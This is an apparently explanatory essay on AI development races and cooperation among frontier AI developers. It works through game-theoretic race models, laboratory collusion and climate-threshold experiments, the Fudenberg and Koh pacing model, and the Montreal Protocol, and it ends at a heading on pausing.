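If defence became strong enough, protection against careless developers would depend mainly on whoever had the best defensive systems, and AI safety would become more like a best-shot problem. A careful developer could then argue that the world is safer if it stays ahead of less careful rivals. But any developer can make that argument about itself, and if several acted on it, they would be racing each other.

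## How does a winner-take-all prize change the incentives?

A country that fails to cut its emissions mainly saves money, while a developer that hurries also takes business from careful rivals. In the two-developer example, the hurrying developer gained 31 and its rival lost 41. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also assumes that a firm's profit falls as its rival's capability rises. A careful developer therefore has reason to hurry both because it might get ahead and because it might otherwise lose what it has.

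Both reasons are strongest when the prize is winner-take-all, meaning that it goes wholly or mostly to whoever finishes first.

### The basic race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, that is equally likely to take any value from 0 to a maximum, *μ*. Each then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

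Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. A company that expects to go bankrupt if it comes second has an *e* close to 1 even if it does not hate its rival, so *e* measures how far the prize is winner-take-all.

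The maximum, *μ*, measures how much skill matters compared with dropping precautions. If it is 0.5, the least capable team can beat the most capable one by dropping all its precautions while the other keeps all of its own. If it is 5, doing so closes only a fifth of the skill gap between them.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Take five teams with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, each with a safety level of 0.4. If one of them trims its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/2, or 0.005. Winning is worth 0.4 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.002. But it would have won one time in five anyway, and each of those wins is now riskier by 0.01, which costs it 0.002. Gain and cost are equal, so no team wants to change, and the race ends in disaster 60 per cent of the time. In general, with *n* teams,

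*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

The formula also shows why extra teams add danger. Trimming safety improves a team's odds of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but a team in a field of ten has only a one-in-ten chance of winning anyway, so it has less to lose by being reckless. With ten teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

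### What each team knows

If each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not the others', it chooses a safety level of *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a limit of 1. Capable teams can be careful because they will probably win anyway, while weak ones take more risks.

If everyone knows everything, only the gap between the best two teams matters. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and the enmity *e* is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team can overtake it only by going below 0.3, and winning that way is worth at most 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − 0.5) × 0.6, which is also 0.3, so the second team has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team would gain by overtaking. The leader's safety level is therefore the gap divided by *e*, so with the same lead of 0.3 it would be half as high if *e* were 1.

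Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the chance of disaster in each case.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Range of skill (*μ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
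| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Halving the enmity nearly halves the danger for two informed teams. The danger is always lowest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own, which surprised Armstrong and his co-authors. Whether it is safer for teams to hide their capabilities from one another depends on the other values in the table. Openness is safer in the fourth row, where skill counts for little and enmity is moderate, and more dangerous in the last two. When skill counts for a lot and capabilities are private, a reckless winner is rare because one emerges only if every team is weak, whereas public capabilities can produce one whenever two strong teams happen to be close.

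The last two rows also contain an exception to the rule that more teams mean more risk. With private knowledge, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 to 1 per cent, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. With public knowledge, the same change doubles the risk.

In 2013, Armstrong and his co-authors thought AI research was close to the case of complete ignorance, because nobody knew which approach would work. That is no longer true. Developers now sell their models, so anybody can test them, and each developer has a fair idea of where it stands. The information case closest to reality is now the one that is most dangerous in most of the table, although developers can still hide models they have not released.

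### Luck, laggards and crowded markets

In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck by making the chance of winning depend on the gap in scores and on a number called decisiveness. A team that is 0.1 ahead wins 55 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 2, and 99 per cent of the time if it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety improves a team's chance of winning more when luck matters less.

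Luck also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In the worked example, it does so only when decisiveness is above about 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time. Below that, public knowledge is safer, partly because rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists kept publishing important results. As the estimates converged and a bomb began to look feasible, the Americans stopped publishing, spent far more money and took less time over safety. One episode cannot prove the mechanism, and the worsening war may also explain these changes.

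They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are equally dangerous and *e* is 1, each side's safety can fall to half its former level, because each now controls only half of the risk. Several careless developers are then worse than a single careless winner, as in the calculations of combined risk.

Both models treat the race as a single decision. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models it over time. Two states gain knowledge at random intervals, and in each period either can deploy the technology or wait. Deploying at the limit of its knowledge gives a state the best chance of winning and the highest risk of disaster. A state that reaches the third and highest level of knowledge can deploy safely.

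Suppose two states are level, both short of that point, and each has an even chance of winning if both wait. If victory counts as 0, a rival's victory as −*e* and disaster as −1, then with *e* = 0.6 waiting is worth −0.3 to each. One state could instead deploy a modest version that has a 5 per cent chance of disaster, a 45 per cent chance of victory and a 50 per cent chance of changing nothing. Deploying it is worth −0.05 − 0.5 × 0.3, or −0.2, so the state goes ahead. If *e* were 0.1, waiting would be worth −0.05 and deploying −0.075, so the state would wait. The two options are worth the same when *e* is 0.2.

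When enmity is high, the most dangerous competitor may be one that is behind but still has a chance of winning. It understands the technology less well than the leader, so any version strong enough to win is riskier in its hands. If it catches up, it can achieve the same performance more safely and may become more cautious. This reverses one of Armstrong's results, in which a close race is more dangerous. The laggard waits if enmity is lower or it has no real chance of winning, and a gap is then safer than a tie.

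An experiment supports the worry about laggards. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of players choose safe or unsafe development over a race that lasted nine rounds on average. A safe round moved a player one step forward and an unsafe round moved them a step and a half. Unsafe play also earned more in every round, but nine unsafe rounds against a careful opponent brought in only about 22, while the player ahead at the end won a prize of 100. Players turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. Only players who won or tied risked a setback, so the experiment tests the pull of the prize but leaves out the danger to everyone else.

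Partial improvements in safety can also increase the overall danger in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model. In one example, with *e* at 0.3, both states wait at first if deploying at the limit of their knowledge carries more than about a 20 per cent risk of disaster. If research lowers that risk to 16 per cent, both deploy at every stage, and the overall danger rises. It falls again only with further improvements.

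*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes into speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they would all expect to be better off if nobody built AGI. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose a disaster costs a firm 100, the prize is worth 100, and a rival is already racing with a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Staying out is worth −60. If joining raises the chance of disaster to 65 per cent and gives the firm even odds of winning if there is no disaster, joining is worth −65 + 17.5, or −47.5. The firm therefore does better by joining,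 even though it still expects a loss.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but in a market below the critical size it also leaves more for safety. Limiting each firm's chips could therefore increase the danger in a market with few firms and reduce it in a crowded one.

### How much of the race is due to the prize?

Developers have two reasons to go too fast. They are competing for a prize, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate the two effects by modelling the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a rule that held all three to the pace that suits them best as a group,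 it would take 69 months, with a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe.

Removing the prize before making any other change, so that a laboratory earns the same whoever arrives first, closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk. Removing it after laboratories have been made to count the whole danger closes a smaller share. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the gap. That average falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

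These percentages rest partly on Gan's assumption that racing laboratories put half their chips into research. Gan then set the pull of the prize at whatever strength would make them do so. At that speed, waiting another month would lower the cumulative danger by 0.083. Impatience and the unshared part of the danger could explain forgoing a reduction of only 0.0075, so the prize has to explain the rest. The calculation shows how strong the prize must be if laboratories race that hard, but it is not independent evidence that the prize is that strong or the danger that high.

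### Is the prize really winner-take-all?

The size of the prize determines how much risk a competitor will take. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a country a payoff of 1 for winning safely and 1 − *W* for losing safely, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Suppose two countries are level, one could raise its odds of winning from 50 to 73 per cent by racing while the other does not, and a disaster would leave both with nothing.

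| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Highest risk of disaster at which racing alone pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 5% |

So far, coming first in AI has brought a temporary advantage. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and kept a clear lead for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published an open-weight model with similar scores in mathematics and programming. Anthropic thinks the main American developers are now often only a few months apart. Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023.

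The first company has not taken all the business either. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell competing models, and Anthropic, founded more than five years after OpenAI, now claims to have pulled ahead. Its chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic has sometimes given up substantial parts of its "commercial lead" for its mission. Amodei is describing his own firm, but if he is even roughly right, the leader has changed within a few years of ChatGPT.

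According to Dasdan, a winner-take-all prize might not appear if several developers arrive close together, others discover the same methods independently, or spies steal them. Publication would have a similar effect. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that is best for the group. Real releases come late and omit much. They also give dangerous capabilities to people outside the race, so publication can shrink the prize but increase the number of actors who have to be careful.

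Past lags are a weak guide to the effects of a winner-take-all prize, because nobody has yet won one. Being three months behind with a chatbot means losing some customers for that time, but being three months behind a rival whose AI could disable an army's computers might mean losing permanently.

### Could a small lead become permanent?

People who expect a lasting winner usually point to self-improvement. Once AI systems do much of AI research, a better system produces its successor sooner, so the leader's advantage compounds. A developer with a lead of a few months might then end up years ahead.

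We can check the first part of this argument using Gan's assumptions. Capability rises from 0 to 1 over 18 months, and research with a given number of chips becomes ten times as fast over that time. The leader reaches the halfway mark only after about 15 months. Suppose a second laboratory has as many chips but reaches the starting point three months later.

| | Month 3 | Month 18 |
|---|---|---|
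| Leader's capability | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Follower's capability | 0 | 0.71 |

The gap in capability has grown sevenfold, but the follower reaches a capability of 1 only about five weeks after the leader. Its delay has shrunk from three months because both laboratories' stocks of chips keep growing, so the follower does its research when chips are more plentiful. Self-improvement widens the gap in capability but doesn't explain the shorter delay. The delay would still be about five weeks if research sped up only because chips became more plentiful and the leader still took 18 months. Even a laboratory that devotes half as much computing power to research finishes in about 22 months instead of 18.

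The leader would therefore have to do something with a small lead to make it permanent, such as buying up scarce chips, damaging its rivals' computers or giving its government a military advantage. The model also stops at 1, and if progress beyond that point were fast enough, a five-week lead might be enough. *Why AGI is not like climate change* contrasts this with nuclear weapons, where a country that is struck first can still strike back, and suggests that nobody could retaliate against the first developer to control a superintelligence. But it also points out that hacking, stolen models and open releases make it unlikely that a winner would stay ahead.

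The more complete the prize looks, the more dangerous it also becomes for anyone to pursue, because a threatened rival may act before the race is over. If a government believed that another was weeks away from lasting dominance, it would have good reason to sabotage or even attack the project.

The evidence on self-improvement is still indirect. Amodei, who heads a leading AI developer, treats full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors, as a practical possibility, and he proposes a legal speed limit to prevent it. His proposal does not show that the first company to get there would stay ahead. Followers have caught up quickly in the past, which counts against a permanent lead, but the best-documented cases date from when people still did nearly all the research. A better test would be whether followers take longer to match each new model as AI does more of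 the research.

### Racing for a prize that may not exist

In all these models, behaviour depends on what the competitors expect to win. Suppose two teams in Armstrong's model know nothing about anyone's capability, and *μ* = 1. If both correctly think that losing is only slightly worse than winning (*e* = 0.2), they choose complete safety. If both wrongly think that *e* is 1, they choose a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster, just as they would if the prize really were winner-take-all.

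According to *Why AGI is not like climate change*, the prize looks absolute to people who believe that the first superintelligence would end strategic competition, that its owner would capture most of the value of automation, and that everybody else would become irrelevant. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that fear of a rival's decisive advantage could lead otherwise responsible officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Companies raising money also have some reason to encourage these beliefs, since investors pay more for a share in a larger prize.

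Beliefs about a rival's progress can be just as wrong. Emery-Xu and his co-authors describe how Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production in the late 1950s, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Americans built as fast as they could. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to their 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Learning the truth did not stop the race, perhaps because by then each side had the other's real missiles to worry about.

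Albert Einstein regretted a similar error. He said after the war that he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

### Races that do good

Rivalry can also push people towards what everyone needs. Governments and companies compete to make solar panels and batteries, and that competition makes clean energy cheaper.

Suppose two countries can each spend 10 on subsidising their solar factories, and each subsidy makes panels cheaper, which is worth 8 to each country. Without rivalry, neither subsidises, because it would spend 10 to gain 8, although each would be 6 better off if both did. Now suppose that a country that subsidises alone also takes business worth 5 from the other.

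| | Other does not subsidise | Other subsidises |
|---|---|---|
| **Country does not subsidise** | 0 | 3 |
| **Country subsidises** | 3 | 6 |

Subsidising is now the better choice in both columns. Each country pays because it wants the factories, and each ends up with 6 instead of nothing. Countries free-ride because part of the benefit goes abroad, and the rivalry makes up for that part.

The competitors in such a race may do badly. Chinese companies make most of the world's solar panels, and several of the largest reported heavy losses for 2024 after a long price war, while their customers got the cheapest panels in history. The winner also does not take everything, because a country with no solar factories can still use the panels it has bought, although it may come to depend on one foreign supplier for more of them.

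Amodei claims that AI developers can run a race of this kind over safety. He says Anthropic has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that after a few such messages those companies became much more interested in the practice. This works only if staff or customers can see the practice and care about it, as with the safer product that buyers will pay for. It is less likely to work for precautions that nobody outside the company can check. Amodei admits that a company influences others more when it leads, but that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field.

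## Does having few actors make agreement easier?

In most race models, the danger grows as competitors join, so it may seem lucky that frontier AI has so few developers. Economist Mancur Olson's 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action* made the classic argument that small groups cooperate more easily. Suppose a shared benefit costs 10 to provide and is worth 30 in total, split equally among the members. In a group of two, each member gets 15, so either would pay the whole cost alone if it had to. Olson called such a group privileged. In a group of five, each gets 6, so nobody would pay alone, but everyone would notice if one member stopped contributing. In a group of 1,000, each gets 0.03, and one missing contribution makes no visible difference. Olson thought a group this large would act only if something compelled its members or rewarded them separately for taking part.

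Frontier AI has roughly five to ten developers, and emissions are about as concentrated as if seven countries each produced an equal share. Both groups fall in Olson's middle range, where he thought members might or might not cooperate. Members who notice cheating can respond, and cooperation depends on how well their response deters it.

### How much the future has to matter

Suppose *n* equal sellers agree to charge a monopoly price and share a profit of 100 a year. Each gets 100/*n*. A seller that undercuts the others slightly takes the whole 100 for one year, and then the others start a price war that leaves nobody any profit. Let *δ* be the value today of 1 unit of next year's profit. Keeping to the agreement for ever is worth

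(100/*n*) × (1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …) = 100 / (*n*(1 − *δ*)),

which is at least 100 when *δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. Two sellers can sustain the agreement if they value next year's profit at half of this year's. Five sellers need a *δ* of 0.8, and a hundred need 0.99. More sellers make cheating more tempting, because the cheat captures more of its rivals' business and gives up a smaller share of its own.

Fear that the contest will soon end and slow detection of cheating both weaken an agreement, as extra sellers do. If a developer sees a one-in-four chance that the next round will settle the race for good, its *δ* can't be higher than 0.75, which is enough for an agreement among four sellers but not among five. If the others take *k* years to notice a cheat, *δ* to the power *k* has to reach 1 − 1/*n*. Two sellers who take three years to notice need a *δ* of about 0.79, almost as high as five sellers need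 if they notice after one year.

Having more actors does not always make cooperation harder, though. In the abatement game, a cut costs a country 10 and benefits every country. If all countries stop cutting forever once one of them cheats, the effect of adding countries depends on whether each cut gives every country a fixed benefit or produces a fixed total benefit that is split among them.

| Number of actors | Sellers sharing a monopoly profit | Countries, each cut worth 4 to every country | Countries, each cut worth 20 in total |
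|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

The table gives the lowest *δ* that sustains cooperation. In the middle column, a hundred countries need less patience than five, because a country that cheats saves 6 either way but loses far more when a hundred countries stop cutting emissions. Pecorino (1999), in *The effect of group size on public good provision in a repeated game setting*, found the same pattern in a related model, where the patience needed for cooperation falls towards zero as the group grows if the level of provision is fixed.

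That result depends on everyone believing the threat of punishment. A seller whose rival undercuts it has already lost its customers, so it gives up nothing by cutting its own price. Barrett objected that countries that punish a cheat by polluting also hurt themselves, so they may prefer to forgive, and the cheat can guess this. Irwin, in *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, concluded that cooperation does better when members can punish a cheat while still cooperating themselves, and when everyone has prompt public information about who is cheating.

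### Two sellers collude and four do not

Economists have tested the effect of the number of actors most directly in laboratory markets. In the usual design, each player acts as a firm and decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. If the price is 120 minus total output and production costs nothing, the firms earn the most as a group by producing 60 in total. They produce more than 60 if each chooses the output that is best for itself given what the others produce.

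| Sellers | Total output when each looks after itself | Their joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 80 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 90 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 96 | 2,304 |
| 5 | 100 | 2,000 |

Five sellers would gain 1,600 by agreeing and two would gain only 400, so the larger group has more reason to agree, but in laboratory experiments larger groups collude less. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones with two, three, four and five firms under the same rules. Pairs managed some collusion. Groups of three tended to produce the amount that self-interest predicts. Groups of four or five never colluded and typically produced at least the amount that self-interest predicts.

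Later studies mostly found the same result. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* cites several, including one in which Fonseca and colleagues found more collusion as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. Waichman and colleagues found collusion more often with two firms than with three, although the difference was not significant among the managers who took part. Both teams report these effects for sellers who could not communicate. Two such sellers can still interpret each other's moves, but in a group of five nobody can tell whom a price cut is meant to punish. Communication may make up for some of this, as it did for Ostrom's eight players.

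There are therefore too many frontier developers for the kind of unspoken restraint that pairs achieve. These experiments also leave out the risk of disaster, which is what worries people most about AI, because a group that fails to collude only earns less.

### A disaster everyone wants to avoid

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, gave groups of six students €40 each. Over ten rounds, each student could put €0, €2 or €4 a round into a climate fund. If a group's fund fell short of €120, its members had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance, depending on the version, of losing whatever they had kept. A student who paid a fair share of €20 kept the other €20 if the group succeeded. A student who paid nothing, in a group that failed, would keep an average of €4 in the first version, €20 in the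 second and €36 in the third. Five of the ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, one did at 50 per cent, and none did at 10 per cent, so groups of only six could still fail even at the highest risk.

Players who could announce their plans did much better. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip the group bought paid €0.05 to each member. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged how many chips they would buy themselves, but they could change their minds.

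If everyone buys 15 chips, each spends €6. A student who then buys none saves €6 but loses a little more than €15, so keeping the pledge is better as long as the others keep theirs. Eight of ten groups avoided the disaster. In each of the two that failed, one student had contributed far less than promised. In another version, the students knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten groups avoided the disaster.

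Barrett and Dannenberg then hid the threshold, which could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. In that range, an extra €1 chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point. The chip is worth 20 cents to its buyer, counting the 5-cent payment, and €2 to the group. The group does best by buying all 200 chips, but no member gains by buying its share. On average, the ten groups proposed 166 chips, pledged 158 and bought 77. Another ten groups, who knew neither the threshold nor the loss, did no better. Sixteen of these 20 groups bought so few chips that disaster was certain. The other four had at least an 80 per cent chance of disaster, and all four suffered it.

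Every group had ten members, so the number of actors can't explain the difference between 18 successes in 20 and none. The range of possible thresholds was 100 chips wide. With the same payoffs, an expensive chip would be worth its price to the buyer if that range were narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested such a cutoff in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that behaviour changed sharply around it. An uncertain threshold may still be better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites evidence that groups cooperate more when they know a threshold exists, even if they don't know where it is.

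Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be to cause a catastrophe, so frontier developers resemble the groups that failed more than those that succeeded. A reliable test for dangerous capabilities might therefore do more to help them agree than a merger between two of them would.

### Small groups of researchers

LaCroix and Mohseni also found that small groups cooperate better, and concluded that AI policy agreements should target small, decentralised groups. The players in their model are individual AI researchers, not companies. The 100 researchers work in groups of up to 20, and each decides whether to follow an ethical guideline at some cost. If too few members of a group follow it, everyone in that group risks losing part of their income. Researchers tend to copy others who are doing better, so the choice that earns more tends to spread.

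Following the guideline is worthwhile when what a person gives up by doing so is less than the expected loss from failure multiplied by the chance that their choice decides whether the group succeeds. The table shows that chance when success requires half of the group to comply.

| Group size | Half the population complies | One person in ten complies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 38% | 5% |
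| 10 | 25% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 18% | 0.003% |

In a pair, cooperation can start even when almost no one complies, because each researcher's choice will probably decide the outcome. In a group of 20, a lone cooperator gives up income without changing the outcome. If the expected loss from failure were half a researcher's income, complying would be worth up to 45 per cent of that income in a pair, but only about 0.002 per cent in a group of 20.

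But the model assumes that if one laboratory ignores the guideline, only its own members suffer. That may be true of damage to a laboratory's reputation or to colleagues' trust in one another's work. When the hazard is shared, however, splitting 100 researchers into 50 pairs doesn't protect a careful pair from a disaster that another pair causes. The result therefore supports building norms within laboratories, where colleagues can observe one another, but is little evidence about agreements between laboratories. LaCroix and Mohseni describe their findings as tentative hypotheses that need evidence and experiments.

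### Two firms and a moving safety line

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia, models two profit-seeking firms that risk a disaster whenever the more capable one gets ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh ask when the firms would keep pace with safety without a government making them.

If a firm has capability *A* and its rival has capability *B*, the firm's profit is proportional to e^(*αA* − *βB*). Its own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate *β*. One of the paper's examples sets *α* at 2, *β* at 1, safety's speed at 0.5 and the maximum speed of development at 1. A firm that paces, moving at 0.5 instead of 1, lowers the growth rate of its profit by 2 × 0.5, or 1. If its rival paces too, the rival's slower progress adds back 1 × 0.5, so the net reduction is 0.5, half as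 much as when the firm paces alone.

The firms compare these costs with the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make an endless race worth the same as it is under the actual danger, which may rise as capability moves further ahead of safety. The next table uses a discount rate of 3, as in the example, and gives each outcome as a multiple of the firm's current rate of profit.

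| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | Leader paces, distant rival races | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Only racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Only pacing |

Below a hazard of 0.5, both firms prefer racing over joint restraint. An agreement to pace permanently would fail, because a firm that races from a tie can secure at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms are in a stag hunt, and each needs assurance that the other will pace. Above 1, even a leader whose rival is racing gains by holding back for a while, so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

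A leader that paces stays level with safety while its rival races to catch up, and then the two advance together, so the leader gives up its whole lead. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9, in which the leader is level with safety and slightly ahead of its rival. If the rival will never stop racing, pacing until the rival catches up and then racing is worth 0.340 to the leader, while racing at once is worth 0.345. The leader holds back only if it expects the rival to stop on catching up. If safety is too far behind, the leader races whatever it expects.

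The unit of time in these figures is arbitrary. If it were a decade, the discount rate would be 30 per cent a year, and the firms would be in the middle range when the danger of disaster was between about 5 and 10 per cent a year. The limits of that range depend on how profitable speed is. If *α* and *β* doubled, both limits would double, so firms whose profits grow faster would accept more danger before holding back. Faster safety research lowers the limits, because pacing then slows growth less. If safety advanced at 0.9 instead of 0.5, they would fall to 0.1 and 0.2 per unit of time.

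In the middle range, the firms keep their agreement because each threatens to race forever if the other breaks it, which is Nash's unforgiving strategy. Racing is each firm's best reply to a rival that is racing, so the threat is believable if neither expects the other to relent. But racing also hurts the firm that punishes, just as polluting hurts a country that uses it as punishment. At a hazard of 0.9, each firm's payoff falls from 0.400 to 0.345. Both would therefore gain by forgiving a breach and starting again, and a firm that expects forgiveness has less reason to keep its word.

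### Hidden models

Developers use their newest models internally before they release them, so a rival may not learn of a breach for months. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay, *L*, between building a model and deploying it. Until the firm deploys the new model, it earns no money, creates no danger and is invisible to the rival. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces is ahead by 0.5 × *L* when the rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but both move at the same top speed, so it can't close the gap, and the cheat earns more than its rival until a disaster ends the game.

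If the effective hazard is below 0.5, the firms race however short the delay is. If it is 1 or more, they can pace however long the delay is, because the danger of racing outweighs the gain from even a secret lead. In between, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. The longest delay that still allows pacing is about 0.09 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9. If a unit is a decade, these delays are about ten months, two years and eight months, and six years. If profits, danger and discounting all ran ten times as fast, the ten-month limit would be about a month.

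The paper suggests letting outsiders see the hidden models, for example by having evaluators from a body such as METR work inside the companies. A firm that allows this gives up its own chance to cheat, so its rival has reason to believe its promise. Inspection helps only in the middle range of perceived danger. If both firms think the danger is too small to justify pacing, an inspector will only confirm that both are racing.

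### What a third firm would change

The model has two firms and allows no others to enter. Because the danger depends on the most capable firm, a third firm that kept racing would end the benefit of pacing once it reached the front. Suppose two leaders pace at half the maximum speed and an outsider racing at full speed starts three months of full-speed progress behind. The outsider would catch up in six months, or in four years if it started two years behind. An agreement among the leaders can therefore gain time roughly in proportion to their lead, but the outsider eventually has to join. If the main American developers are only a few months apart, as Anthropic thinks, an agreement that left one of them out would not gain much time.

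Each new member also makes retaliation harder to threaten. If one of two firms cheats, the other knows it must respond, but if one of six cheats, the other five can keep pacing, and each may want the others to do the punishing. A sixth firm can also reach the frontier more easily when five are pacing, since the frontier is moving more slowly.

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know how dangerous racing is and can see how far safety has advanced. The threshold experiments suggest that rivals might not agree as easily without that knowledge. On the other hand, a disaster in the model costs the firms only their future profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

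### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known environmental agreement about an industry with few producers. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. A small group of chemical companies made most of them, and the largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the world market.

The small number of producers may have helped the treaty succeed, but so may cheap substitutes and the trade restrictions that Barrett and Dannenberg credit with enforcing it. A country will join if losing the trade would cost it more than it saves by not cutting, and if it expects enough others to join.

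In the ten-country abatement game, a country that stays out of the treaty saves 10 and loses 2, so it gains 8. Suppose each member refuses to trade with outsiders, and each refusal lowers an outsider's payoff by 1.5.

| Other countries in the treaty | Gain from staying out | Gain from staying out if a cut costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| 6 | −1 | −6 |
| 9 | −5.5 | −10.5 |

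If cuts cost 10, a country does better to join once six others have. If a substitute halves the cost, three others are enough. If the substitute costs only 1 more than the old chemical, the country cuts even with no treaty, because its own cut is worth 2 to it. The trade penalty grows with every new member, so a large membership strengthens the treaty, the reverse of Olson's argument. Members lose some trade by penalizing outsiders, but they keep cutting, so the penalty doesn't harm the ozone layer as punishing by polluting would.

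The number of producers does not appear in this calculation, but having few of them probably helped in other ways. Governments had few factories to watch and few companies to persuade, and a company that expected to lead in the replacement chemicals might gain from a ban on the old ones. One treaty is not enough to tell how much each factor contributed. Having few producers may have made the first agreement easier to reach, but a small membership did not keep the treaty together, since the number of governments in it grew from about two dozen to nearly 200 while its limits became stricter.

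Frontier AI is at least as concentrated as the CFC industry was, but it has no obvious counterpart to the chemicals that replaced CFCs. Refrigerators with the new coolants kept food just as cold, so buyers gave up very little. An AI developer that slows down sells a less capable model than it could have built, and in Fudenberg and Koh's example, two firms that slow down together give up half the growth in their profits.

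## What happened when AI companies tried to slow down together?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can hold back together if racing looks dangerous enough and neither can cheat for long without being caught. In 2026 the leading American developers publicly tried something similar, but there were more of them and they knew much less about one another's plans.

### Pausing alone

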